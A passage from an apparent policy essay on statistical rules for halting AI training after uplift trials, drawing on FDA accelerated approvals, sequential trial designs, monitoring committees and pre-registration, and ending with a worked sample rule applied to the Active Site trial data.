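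Two studies show how these decisions turned out. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026), from the consultancy Precision AQ, covers approvals by the FDA's main drug center across all diseases. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) follows cancer approvals until August 2024.

| | All diseases, 1992–2025 | Cancer, 1992–2022 |
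|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approvals | 291 | 167 |
| Converted to traditional approval | 60% | 61% |
| Withdrawn | 14% | 19% |
| Still unresolved | 26% | 20% |
| Withdrawn, as a share of resolved cases | 19% | 23% |

About one in five resolved approvals therefore ended in withdrawal. The share of drugs without a meaningful benefit is probably higher. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that a third of the cancer drugs approved on the basis of delayed tumor growth between 2013 and 2017, and later converted, had not been shown to improve survival or quality of life. But by one estimate they cite, early access had also given 911,000 cancer patients a total of 263,000 additional years of life by 2022.

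The cancer withdrawals took a median of 3.8 years. The median was also 3.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at approval, but 7.3 years when it was not. This comparison is rough because there were only 31 withdrawals and their times varied widely. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) found that the median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. Part of that fall may be an artifact, because a drug approved in 2018 could not have taken 9.5 years to be withdrawn by 2024.

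Most companies withdraw voluntarily when the FDA asks. Only three have appealed, and those withdrawals took 7, 11 and 30 months. Longer delays often came before the FDA made a request. In 2022, federal inspectors found that of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had trials that were behind schedule. In about ten of the 37 withdrawals with published details, the company had never run the confirmatory trial.

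Congress responded in 2022 by letting FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. It also made companies report progress every 180 days and sped up the withdrawal process. Only one of the three appeals took place under the new powers, and it was the shortest, at seven months.

### Relyvrio

A small trial of the drug Relyvrio led to a decision that a larger trial later reversed. Its maker, Amylyx, tested it on people with ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The first trial had 137 participants and lasted 24 weeks. By the end, the drug group scored an average of 2.32 points higher than the placebo group on a 48-point scale of daily functioning (P = 0.03).

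That P value is weaker evidence than it looks. Even with the most favorable assumption about the size of the benefit, the data are only about ten times as likely if the drug works as if it does not. Someone who gave the drug a 10% chance of working before the trial should have raised that to only a little over 50%.

In March 2022, FDA's advisers voted 6 to 4 that the evidence did not establish that Amylyx's drug worked. FDA reconvened them in September to consider further analyses, and they voted 7 to 2 in favor. At the second meeting, Amylyx said it was prepared to withdraw the drug if a larger ongoing trial failed. FDA granted traditional approval later that month, so the drug never had to meet the formal conditions of accelerated approval.

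The larger trial enrolled 664 people for 48 weeks and found no significant benefit (P = 0.67). Amylyx announced the result in March 2024 and began withdrawing the drug in April, about 18 months after approval. This was quick compared with the cancer withdrawals, largely because the larger trial was already running, but it also depended on Amylyx keeping its promise to withdraw the drug.

### Eteplirsen and aducanumab

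The FDA handled eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, very differently. Boys with this disease have almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need, and the drug makes the body produce a shortened version of it. People with a milder form of muscular dystrophy typically have 10% to 50% of the normal level. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of normal to be reasonably likely to help.

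Patients in the eteplirsen trials reached less than 1% of the normal level of dystrophin, a muscle protein, and showed no improvement in a six-minute walking test. The FDA still granted accelerated approval in 2016. Some FDA staff thought patients needed to reach 10% to benefit, but this had no effect on the decision because it wasn't a binding threshold. The drug's maker, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirmatory data and was still selling the drug in April 2026.

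FDA overruled its outside advisers on aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. They had voted against traditional approval because the evidence that the drug helped patients was too weak. In June 2021, FDA instead granted accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid plaque from the brain. Three advisers resigned. A congressional investigation later raised the possibility that FDA had used the accelerated pathway to get around inadequate clinical evidence. Biogen had priced the drug at $56,000 a year, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for it only under certain conditions.

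A surrogate is most useful when the real outcome is not yet known. The FDA used one here after trials had measured the real outcome and the advisers had found the evidence inadequate. The equivalent in an uplift trial would be to find worrying results in the laboratory and then clear the model because it scored poorly on a written test.

A failed confirmatory trial doesn't always lead to withdrawal either. In a trial of Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys, motor function improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale in treated patients and by 1.9 points in those given placebo, and the difference was not statistically significant. FDA still converted the accelerated approval to full approval for patients who could walk. Some secondary measures had improved, although the trial wasn't designed to support conclusions about them, and families argued that the improvements mattered to them. This flexibility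 may be humane when patients have a fatal disease and few options, but it makes it hard to know in advance what result would count as failure.

### What a halt rule can borrow

The most useful idea is a provisional decision with a deadline for better evidence. A state could let training continue for a fixed period after a borderline result if a larger trial had already begun recruiting. Permission should expire automatically unless the larger trial supports continuing. Accelerated drug approvals stay in force until someone ends them, so eteplirsen remained on sale for ten years without confirmation of its benefit.

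The deadline would also have to be much shorter than in medicine. Even the fastest contested drug withdrawal took seven months, and several new models could appear in that time. If the larger trial can't finish within a few months, it is safer to halt training provisionally than to let it continue.

A halt rule could also combine several weak sources of evidence, as the FDA does when it accepts one trial plus confirmatory evidence. Suppose a rule's writers start with a 5% chance that a model doubles novices' success. They then get results from a laboratory trial, a written test and specialists' questioning of the model. Each result is three times as likely if the model doubles success as it is if the model has no effect. If the three sources are independent, they raise the chance to 59%. If they all reflect the same error, such as testing the model with poor instructions, they may count as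 only one source, which would raise the chance to 14%.

The FDA similarly says that two drug trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones, because the same hidden flaw is less likely to affect both. Like a prior, the list of sources that a halt rule will count should be set before any of them produces results.

The third lesson is to state openly how far the standard of evidence can be loosened. FDA's 2026 guidance says it may accept a looser significance level in some cases if the company specifies it in advance, justifies it and gets FDA's agreement. Suppose a rare-disease trial has only 50% power at the usual one-sided 2.5% level. Loosening the level to 10% raises the power to about 75%. If half of such drugs work, it also raises the share of positive results that are false from about 5% to about 12%. Patients and doctors can debate whether the extra power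 justifies the extra false positives because they can see both figures. Nobody could have debated eteplirsen's 1% this way before FDA accepted it.

The writers of a halt rule must also say whether they will accept weaker evidence of uplift as grounds for halting or weaker evidence of safety as grounds for continuing. The FDA accepts weaker evidence for some drugs because rejecting a good one can deprive dying patients of their only treatment. If failing to halt when the model does provide uplift is worse than halting when it doesn't, the same reasoning favors halting on weaker evidence of uplift.

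### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A new drug stays off the market until FDA approves it, but AI training continues unless someone stops it. A drug company has to finish its trial before it can sell the drug, and the 35 late confirmatory trials suggest how much its motivation weakens once sales begin. An AI developer has that weaker motivation from the start, because it can keep training without finishing a trial. Copying FDA's standards of evidence would achieve little without a power like FDA's to withhold permission.

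A drug company wants its trial to find an effect. EMA warns that errors and missing data usually make a real difference between treatments harder to see, so the company has good reason to prevent them. Most of the usual safeguards, such as blinding and strict significance levels, protect against exaggerated benefits. An uplift trial also needs safeguards against understating the uplift, because the AI developer may prefer to find none.

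FDA notes that when a company wants to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one, finding no difference could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. An uplift trial that finds no difference is similarly ambiguous. One solution would be to add a third group tutored by a human expert in the task. If even the tutored group did no better than the internet group, the trial shouldn't count as evidence that the model is safe. The extra group would make the trial more expensive, but it would test whether the trial can detect uplift.

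Patients in drug trials also accept risks for their own possible benefit. One reason FDA gives for flexibility is that these patients are willing to accept less certainty in return for earlier treatment. The people an AI-assisted attack would kill have made no such choice, so a developer can't use patients' consent to justify weaker proof of safety.

A drug does not change between trials. Relyvrio was the same compound in 2024 as in 2022, so the larger trial could correct the result of the smaller one. In AI, however, the developer may have a new model by the time a second uplift trial starts, and users may have found better ways to use the old one. A follow-up trial of only the new model can't show whether the first result was a fluke. Testing both models would show this, if the developer had stored the old one, but it would require more participants.

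Finally, regulators can check their standards against decades of outcomes. Tibau and colleagues found that approvals had 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal if the early trial showed little benefit on a standard scale. But 31 withdrawals over three decades were only enough to study about three factors at a time. If states ran two uplift trials a year and reversed 23% of the decisions, they would need more than 60 years to collect 31 reversals.

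States could learn faster by comparing small trials with larger repeats to see how often the small trials' estimates of uplift were wrong. But this would not show whether the margin was right. Unlike the FDA, which can find out whether patients lived longer, states may never know whether a halt prevented an attack.

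## Handling inconclusive results and repeated trials

Suppose five people succeed in the internet arm of a trial the size of Active Site's, and the margin is a risk ratio of 2. The 95% confidence interval then includes the margin if anywhere from 3 to 23 of the 77 people with AI succeed. Three successes would give a risk ratio of about 0.6, and 23 would give about 4.5. A two-way rule based only on whether the interval includes the margin would lead to a halt after both of these results or after neither.

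### A rule with three outcomes

A three-way rule combines the rule-out test with the strict version of the superiority test:

- If the whole interval is below the margin, training continues.
- If the whole interval is above the margin, training halts.
- If the interval includes the margin, a provisional measure takes effect and more data are due by a fixed date.

Statisticians already use similar rules partway through drug trials. *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (2026) describes a trial that stops at its interim analysis if the drug looks very effective or the results are discouraging, and otherwise runs to the end.

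With a margin of 2, the results discussed so far include one of each kind:

| Result | 95% interval | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, cell culture | 0.97–1.62 | Below 2 | Continue |
| Active Site, all three core tasks | 0.24–2.62 | Includes 2 | Provisional measure |
| Novices on screen-based biology tasks | About 2.3–5.0 | Above 2 | Halt |

The cell culture result shouldn't clear a model by itself, because a doubling was impossible on that task. The interval around Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, 0.69 to 2.35, also includes the margin.

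The third outcome may not get a model out of Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity", because a small extension may also be inconclusive. If a second trial of Active Site's size found the same success rate in both arms, the combined interval would run from about 0.38 to 2.07 and still include the margin. If a model's true uplift equals the margin, about 95% of intervals will include it, however many people take part. The rule therefore needs a default for when the deadline passes without a conclusive result.

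### When the deadline passes

If training halts during the extension and stays halted if the results are still inconclusive at the deadline, the default favors the states most worried about the model and any developer that is outside the agreement or behind the halted developer. The halted developer has a strong reason to help finish the trial, while its rivals have a reason to delay it, for example by disputing the task or the choice of participants.

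A halt that lapses by default at the deadline favors the developer, which controls access to the model and can benefit from delay, as some drug companies have under accelerated approval.

Partial limits might allow training up to a fixed amount of computing power and forbid the release of model weights. They lower the stakes for both sides, so neither gains as much by stalling. But they favor developers that already have strong models, because those companies can keep selling them while newcomers cannot catch up.

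METR argues that a few months of elevated risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten a model's safeguards. That argument doesn't apply to releases that nobody can undo, which is a reason to treat them more strictly. Until the data arrive, a reasonable default would keep the ban on releasing weights and the cap on training, but let the developer offer its existing models with safeguards. If the organizers or a rival state caused the delay, the developer could get a limited allowance for more training.

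The deadline also has to be achievable. According to METR, the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million. Most of the cost was fixed, and adding another model would have been straightforward. A three-month deadline is realistic only if a laboratory, staff and an approved protocol are already in place.

### Wald's sequential test

Organizers can sometimes shorten the provisional period by analyzing results as they arrive. The oldest formal method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald described in 1945 and factories used for quality control during the Second World War. Applied to uplift, it works like this:

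1. Choose two hypotheses, such as no uplift and a doubling of the success rate.
2. Choose the acceptable error rates, such as α = 5% for false halts and β = 5% for missed triggers.
3. After each success, recalculate the evidence ratio for a doubling over no uplift, which starts at 1.
4. Halt training if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 19. Let it continue if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), which is 1/19. Otherwise, keep recruiting.

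If the arms are equal in size and successes are rare, the probability that a given success comes from the AI arm is 1/2 if AI gives no uplift and 2/3 if it doubles the success rate. Each success in the AI arm therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio for doubling over no uplift by 4/3, and each success in the internet arm multiplies it by 2/3. Eleven successes in the AI arm and none in the internet arm would halt training. Eight in the internet arm and none in the AI arm would clear the model. Active Site's trial had four successes in the AI arm and five in the internet arm, which gives a ratio of about 0.4, so recruitment would continue.

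If the model has no effect, this test needs just under 50 successes on average, while a fixed-size trial with the same error rates needs about 92. But if the true uplift is about 1.4, between the two hypotheses, the average rises to about 80, and some trials run much longer. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this as a reason medical researchers rarely use Wald's test, and says the test is bound to continue forever in such cases. That is too strong, because the test does eventually stop. But it has no maximum size, and nobody can say beforehand when it will stop, so it is a poor fit for a rule with a deadline.

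### Planned looks at the data

Group-sequential designs set a maximum sample size and allow a few planned analyses, or "looks", along the way. The significance thresholds have to be stricter than usual because every look is another chance for a false positive. If researchers apply the ordinary 5% threshold at each look, the overall false-positive rate rises to about 8% with two looks, 11% with three and 14% with five.

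Two sets of thresholds are standard. Pocock's threshold is the same at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts very strict and ends close to the usual 5%. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* gives the O'Brien-Fleming threshold at look j of K as c × √(K/j) standard errors, where c is the threshold at the last look.

The table shows both applied to a rule-out test with a margin of 2. It assumes 620 people per arm by the end, evenly spaced looks and a success rate of about 6.6%. The P values are two-sided.

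| Look | Pocock: P below | Pocock: clear the model if the ratio is below | O'Brien-Fleming: P below | O'Brien-Fleming: clear the model if the ratio is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.029 | 1.04 | 0.005 | 0.86 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.029 | 1.26 | 0.048 | 1.31 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.022 | 0.86 | 0.0005 | 0.55 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.022 | 1.10 | 0.014 | 1.05 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.022 | 1.23 | 0.045 | 1.30 |

With two looks, at the halfway point Pocock's thresholds would clear about 55% of models that have no effect, compared with 31% for O'Brien-Fleming's. By the end, the totals would be 87% for Pocock and 90% for O'Brien-Fleming. *Online control of the False Discovery Rate in group-sequential platform trials* (2021) found the same trade-off in simulations, where O'Brien-Fleming designs had more power and Pocock designs needed fewer participants.

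**Alpha spending** lets organizers change the timing of the looks. They decide in advance how much of the permitted error rate, α, they may use by each stage. Let t be the share of the planned information collected so far, which in an uplift trial depends mainly on the number of successes. *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (2024) gives the Pocock-type formula for the amount used by t as α × log(1 + (e − 1)t). With a one-sided α of 2.5%, organizers may use 1.55 percentage points by halfway (t = 0.5). The O'Brien-Fleming type allows only 0.15 points by then, leaving nearly all of the 2.5% for the end.

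A trial needs about 85 successes to reliably rule out a doubling, so Active Site's nine would be roughly a tenth of the planned information. A trial like Active Site's would have been an early look at a larger trial, and at that stage the O'Brien-Fleming threshold is practically impossible to reach.

The thresholds for halting and for clearing a model can differ. FDA's guidance on trial monitoring notes that people may stop a drug trial over a weaker trend toward harm than they would require toward benefit. *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* (Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues, 2016) also argues that less evidence should usually be enough to stop for harm, but warns that extreme early results tend to shrink as more patients join. If a missed trigger is much worse than a false halt, a halt rule could use Pocock thresholds for halting and O'Brien-Fleming thresholds for clearing a model.

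A sequential design doesn't help if all the results arrive together. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, notes that adaptive designs may be a poor choice when participants enroll quickly relative to the time needed to measure the outcome. Active Site randomized everyone in one batch and measured success over eight weeks. A sequential version would need to test groups one after another, and three groups would take about six months, by which time the model might be out of date.

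### Error rates over many trials

States might run two trials a year for a decade, each with a false-halt rate of 5%. If all twenty models are harmless and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one false halt is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

One response is a Bonferroni correction across the whole series. Another is to require a second trial to confirm the first. Both bring the chance of any false halt in the series down to about 5%, but they raise missed triggers by different amounts. The table assumes each trial has 80% power at the ordinary threshold:

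| Approach | At least one false halt in 20 harmless models | Missed triggers for each dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64% | 20% |
| Bonferroni correction (P below 0.0025) | 5% | 59% |
| Both of two trials significant | 5% | 36% |
| Bonferroni correction, with trials twice as large | 5% | 17% |

The design in the last row uses as many participants as two separate trials and misses about half as many dangerous models. But a separate second trial can use a different task and laboratory, and so avoid repeating a hidden flaw. It also costs less on average, because only models that fail the first trial need it. Gupta and colleagues recommend a similar separation between preliminary screening signals and confirmed findings of risk. If the first positive result triggers a provisional halt, the developer isn't training more capable models while the second trial runs.

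A halt rule probably shouldn't correct for the whole series of trials. The harm from missing a dangerous model doesn't shrink because states tested nineteen others. Twenty trials of harmless models, each with a 5% false-positive rate, produce one false halt on average. If each false halt has a 10% chance of breaking up the agreement, the overall chance of a breakup is also about 10%. The rule's writers can weigh that risk against the extra triggers a correction would miss.

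A decision rule could also limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of halts triggered by models that aren't dangerous. That share depends on how many of the tested models are dangerous. At 80% power, it is about 6% if ten of twenty models are dangerous and more than half if only one is.

A missed trigger also becomes more likely as trials add up, especially if a developer can keep repeating a trial. A rule-out test the size of Active Site's, with a margin of 2, has about a 3% chance of clearing a model that doubles success. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to 26%. Every trial of a model should therefore count toward the decision, including abandoned ones.

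Pooling trials reduces noise, but the trials have to measure the same thing. The ten-person Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues used a different task from Active Site's trial. Combining the two results in the usual way moves the ratio from Active Site's 0.79 to about 1.15 and the interval to roughly 0.42–3.2. At a margin of 3, training could continue based on Active Site's result alone, but not based on the combined result.

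Pooling across models can also hide a dangerous one. If four models have no effect and a fifth triples success, five equally precise trials give an average ratio of about 1.25. This could happen in practice, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back novices in 2025. Pooling is safest for repeated trials of one model. It also needs sequential thresholds, because every update is another look at the data.

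METR suggests that a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as developers release new models. Several models could then share one internet group, which would save money. But if that group did badly by chance, every model compared with it would look dangerous, so false halts would come in clusters.

### What data monitoring committees do

In medicine, an independent data monitoring committee usually looks at the interim results. Its members see outcomes by treatment group while the trial is running and advise the company or agency paying for it. FDA says a committee may have as few as three members, mostly clinicians plus at least one statistician. It recommends leaving out the trial's investigators and anyone with a serious financial conflict, and notes that people with strong views on the treatment may also be a poor choice. (The guidance dates from 2006. FDA's *Use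 of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) would replace it, but is still a draft.)

The committee usually recommends stopping when the data cross a threshold, but FDA doesn't require it to. A statistical threshold generally covers only one outcome, and the committee has to consider all of them. For example, a drug might clearly prevent heart attacks while a new safety problem makes its overall benefit uncertain.

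The statistician Janet Wittes sat on the committee for CURE, a trial of the blood thinner clopidogrel. In *Interim Boundaries or Guidelines* (2022), she recalls that the benefit reached 3.3 standard errors at the second look, above the threshold of 3. The committee let the trial continue, partly because seven brain bleeds had occurred in one group and one in the other, and partly because only three months remained. At the end, clopidogrel had reduced cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes by 20%, and its risk looked much smaller with the extra data, which brought the count of bleeds inside the skull to seven and five.

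The committee for two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab had a rule to declare them futile if, halfway through, each had less than a 20% chance of eventually succeeding, calculated from their pooled data. The chances came out at 0% and 12%, so the committee followed the rule and Biogen announced that it was ending both trials. Calculated from its own data alone, the second trial's chance was 59%. The FDA later said it would have been better not to declare futility. The case shows how a rigid rule can go wrong when its writers assume that two trials will agree, though it doesn't show that aducanumab worked.

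A halt rule has a stronger reason to be binding than a medical trial's stopping rule. A medical committee can use its discretion because its members have no stake in the outcome, but states and developers would put enormous pressure on a committee deciding whether to stop training. That committee still needs some discretion, for instance if it discovers that half of the internet arm had been using AI.

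FDA explains that stopping a drug trial for success before it reaches the threshold makes the false-positive rate impossible to control, while continuing after the threshold does not. A monitoring committee for an uplift trial could likewise be allowed to postpone clearing a model, which wouldn't raise the rate of missed triggers, but not to clear one early. It should also have to record its reasons for departing from the rule. *Multi-centre, randomised, open-label, blinded endpoint assessed, trial of corticosteroids plus intravenous immunoglobulin*, a protocol for a children's heart study, requires this whenever the committee disregards a stopping guideline.

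### Ending a halt

A halt could end because the first result was wrong or because something has changed since. The rule should allow for at least these cases:

- A larger trial, analyzed together with the original data, gives an interval entirely below the margin.
- The developer has added safeguards, and a new trial and independent attacks on those safeguards show that users can no longer get the dangerous help.
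- Outside defenses have improved enough to justify a looser margin. Better screening of DNA orders might do this by making real attacks less likely to succeed.

Clinical trials have procedures for lifting a suspension. Under the protocol for *The SURV1VE trial*, which compares ways of resuscitating newborns, the person in charge can lift one after analyzing its cause and putting corrective actions in place. The investigators and ethics committees then receive the data behind the decision. Someone other than the developer should decide whether to lift a training halt.

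Using the same threshold to start and end a halt can make the decision unstable. Suppose training halts whenever the best estimate is above 2 and resumes whenever it is below 2. If a model's true uplift is exactly 2, each new trial's estimate is about equally likely to be above or below 2, and four trials would produce at least one reversal about seven times out of eight. The three-way rule prevents most of these reversals by starting a halt only when the whole interval is above the margin and ending it only when the whole interval is below the margin.

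The original data should still count after a repeat trial, because results that trigger a halt tend to be too high, and a repeat will usually give a lower figure even if the model hasn't changed. With five successes in Active Site's internet arm, for example, a significant result required a ratio of at least 2.6, so a model that truly doubled success could have triggered a superiority rule only if the trial overestimated its effect.

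Suppose a trial with 350 people per arm finds a ratio of 3.2, and a repeat of the same size finds 1.15. The repeat alone would clear the model at a margin of 2. Together, the two trials give a ratio of about 2.1 and an interval of about 1.5 to 3.0, which calls for a provisional measure. Chance rarely produces two results that far apart, so the organizers should also check whether they ran the trials differently.

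It is reasonable to argue that a halt should be easier to end than to start. A halt may do more harm over time as developers outside the agreement catch up. If a missed trigger was 10 times as bad as a false halt when training stopped, but is only 5 times as bad a year later, the highest acceptable probability of danger rises from about 9% to about 17%. A strict test can also prolong the halt of a model that is below the level of concern. For example, a model with a true uplift of 1.5 would pass a rule-out test with a margin of 2 only about a third of the time, even with 620 people per arm.

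Reviewing the loss ratio on a fixed date is a better way to handle those costs than accepting a weak repeat trial. If the review raises the acceptable probability of danger, training could resume in steps, with a limit on computing power and another trial before each increase in that limit.

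## Writing the rule down and testing it before the trial

A rule that halts training for "significant uplift at the 5% level" could lead to either decision on the Active Site trial's cell culture task, depending on the analysis used. Each row below gives a defensible analysis of the same data and its one-sided P value.

| Analysis | Passed with AI | Passed without AI | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Fisher's exact test (the team's main analysis) | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 0.059 |
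| Only people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 | 0.025 |
| Everyone, with the test the team first registered | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 0.042 |
| Everyone, with poor attenders always counted as failures | 51 of 77 | 40 of 76 | About 0.06 |
| Everyone, with the partial pass mark | 58 of 77 | 49 of 76 | 0.099 |
| Everyone, comparing time to success | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.012 |

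The third and fourth P values are calculated here from the counts, and the rest come from Hong and colleagues. Three of the six analyses would halt training.

The attendance analysis drops 25 people, most of whom had failed the task, and the gap between the arms grows from 14 to 17 percentage points. But attendance comes after random assignment, so if AI helps struggling participants stay in the trial, the people who remain in the two arms are no longer comparable. Including everyone avoids this problem but usually means counting dropouts as failures in both arms, which makes the arms look more alike and so helps the developer. A cautious rule could include everyone in the main analysis and clear a model only if it also passes among regular attenders.

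Similarly, the team's switch to Fisher's exact test was enough on its own to move the p-value for cell culture across the 5% threshold. The team also chose not to correct for testing four separate tasks. With a Bonferroni correction, the significance threshold would have been 0.0125, and only the comparison of times would have met it.

### What the text must fix

"Novices" is too vague a description of the participants. In the Active Site trial, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a nonverbal reasoning test had nearly twice the odds of passing cell culture. Those who took the test averaged about 115, on a scale where the population average is 100. Organizers could therefore shift the success rate by recruiting at a different university.

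The rule should name one stored version of the model, state whether its safeguards are on, and forbid updates during the trial. Active Site gave its AI arm new models on August 7 and August 18. About half the arm had already passed cell culture by then, so the result doesn't describe any single model. Updates can also go unannounced. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version.

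The comparison arm needs a list of permitted tools. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so an internet arm without video would probably have done worse and made AI look more useful.

The endpoint needs a pass mark and a closing date. Half of the AI arm had passed cell culture by about day 31, and half of the internet arm by about day 45. A five-week trial would probably have found a larger ratio between the arms' pass rates than the eight-week one did.

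The margin, the prior and the probability threshold each need a number, and the chosen task must allow a model to exceed the margin.

Finally, the written rule must specify who computes the result and who declares the halt. In the Active Site trial, an independent committee of three, blinded to participants' trial arms, decided which participants had attended enough. The calculation needs similar protection from both pressure and honest mistakes. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, about a quarter of articles in fields that require researchers to share data and code contain non-trivial coding errors. Two teams should therefore compute the result separately. If nobody has a duty to announce the result by a fixed date, a worrying one could go unreported.

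### How often medical trials depart from their plans

Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register trials in advance, but many published papers still don't match the registered plans. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in 2015 and found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58. The papers correctly reported only 76% of the planned primary outcomes and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial.

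Where *COMPare* looked at outcomes, *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses* (Cro, Forbes and colleagues, 2020) looked at the analyses in 89 trials with a public plan. In 54 of them (61%), the published analysis differed from the plan without explanation, or the plan had left a choice open. In 28 trials (31%), the unexplained discrepancy concerned which participants to analyze, the same choice that changes the cell culture result. An older review, *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials*, describes a study of 25 trials, 23 of which reported only one of the two usual analyses, in most cases the one limited to people who had followed the protocol.

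Later studies found lower but still high rates of discrepancies in primary outcomes. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 reviews covering more than 6,000 studies and estimated that 29% to 37% had at least one primary outcome that differed from the registration. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, which covers stomach and liver trials, found discrepancies in 76 of 285, most often in the time of measurement. Not all of these discrepancies are suspicious, because some changes improve a trial. Many of the 70 reviews also did not record whether the researchers had disclosed the change.

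Vague plans are easier to depart from. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) found that only 12.8% of outcomes were completely defined when researchers first registered them. A separate statistical analysis plan seems to help, but Cro and colleagues still found unexplained discrepancies in 48% of trials that had one, compared with 74% of trials that did not.

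To detect departures from the planned outcomes, the *COMPare* team spent between one and seven hours on each trial, finding the protocol or archived registry entry from before the trial began, listing every planned outcome and searching the paper for each one. Language models can now do much of this. Ying and colleagues' system caught 97% of changed outcomes and cost $0.13 to $1.80 per trial. A team drafting a halt rule could run a similar check on its draft to find undefined terms.

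Detecting a departure doesn't correct it, though. Journals published only 23 of the 58 letters that Goldacre and colleagues sent them, after a median delay of 99 days, and two journals rejected every letter. Under a halt rule, someone has to compare the analysis with the plan before anyone announces the decision, because three months later the developer could have trained another model.

*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, raised its pass mark from 90% to 95% after the results of an earlier version were known. The paper discloses the change, which did not affect the latest verdict because the leading model's interval of 87.1% to 96.0% includes both marks. Some data were missing, and the test's software gives no verdict in that case, so the paper applied the rule by hand. A halt rule needs a default for missing data, because otherwise a gap in the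 data could determine whether training continues.

### A complete sample rule

The rule below combines choices that earlier sections explained. Its numbers are examples, and other writers could defend different ones.

| Item | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Participants | 400 adults with at most two weeks of laboratory experience; an outside statistician randomly assigns 200 to each arm |
| Model | One stored version, with safeguards off and no updates |
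| Comparison arm | The public tools that existed when the agreement began, kept unchanged |
| Endpoint | Completing all core tasks within eight weeks, as judged by staff who do not know the arms; about 20% of a pilot group should manage this without the model |
| Failures | Everyone who has not passed by the last day, including people who left |
| Margin | A risk ratio of 2 |
| Prior | Centered on a ratio of 2, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale |
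| Threshold | A loss ratio of 10, so the highest acceptable probability of a doubling or more is 1/11, or 9.1% |
| Decision | Continue at 9.1% or below; full halt above 90.9%; provisional halt in between |
| Provisional halt | No training above a fixed amount of computing power and no release of model weights; these limits also apply while the trial runs |
| Deadline | A second trial of the same size within six months of a provisional halt; if it is late, or the combined probability is still above 9.1%, the halt becomes full |
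| Calculation | Two statistical teams work separately from the same locked data, and the model must pass both among all participants and among regular attenders |
| Declaration | The chair of the monitoring committee announces the result within two weeks of the last session, and any halt begins at once, without a vote |

The prior gives even odds that the model at least doubles success, so a model that reaches the trial needs good evidence to pass. Data from 60 Active Site participants would outweigh the prior.

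Let *a* of the n₁ people with the model succeed, and *b* of the n₀ people without it. Adding one half to each number keeps the formulas usable when a count is zero:

- L = ln[(a + ½)/(n₁ + ½)] − ln[(b + ½)/(n₀ + ½)]
- s² = 1/(a + ½) − 1/(n₁ + ½) + 1/(b + ½) − 1/(n₀ + ½)
- q = 1 − Φ[(ln 2 − L)/(s√(1 + s²))]

L is the estimated log risk ratio, s is its standard error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result, q, is the probability that the model at least doubles the success rate.

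### The sample rule on the Active Site data

Active Site's participants all worked with mid-2025 tools, so its internet arm can stand in for the fixed comparison arm. With four successes among 77 people and five among 76:

1. L is −0.214 and s is 0.615.
2. The margin is (0.693 + 0.214)/0.722 = 1.26 standard deviations above the posterior's center.
3. The probability beyond that point, q, is 10.5%.

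This is above 9.1%, so the rule requires a provisional halt and a second trial. The result for regular attenders is almost the same, at 10.6%. The decision is close, since with three successes in the AI arm instead of four, q would have been 7.3% and training could have continued. Even with four successes, training could have continued if the loss ratio had been below about 8.6.

Trying other counts reveals a mistake in the rule. If nobody in the AI arm had succeeded, q would have been 11.7%, so the model would have failed with zero successes and passed with three. A count of zero makes the standard error so large that the prior dominates. Adding one sentence to the rule before unblinding fixes this: "If a result would clear the model, the same result with fewer successes in the AI arm also clears it."

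### How often the sample rule would halt training

Each trial here produces only two counts, so the chance of a halt can be calculated directly, without a simulation that draws thousands of invented trials from stated assumptions and counts how many lead to a halt. The table gives the chance of a halt of either kind after the first trial, with the extra sentence included.

| True risk ratio | 75 per arm, 6.6% baseline | 200 per arm, 6.6% baseline | 600 per arm, 6.6% baseline | 75 per arm, 20% baseline | 200 per arm, 20% baseline | 600 per arm, 20% baseline |
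|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 34% | 3% | 24% | 2% | Under 1% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 71% | 46% | 66% | 40% | 7% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 91% | 92% | 91% | 91% |
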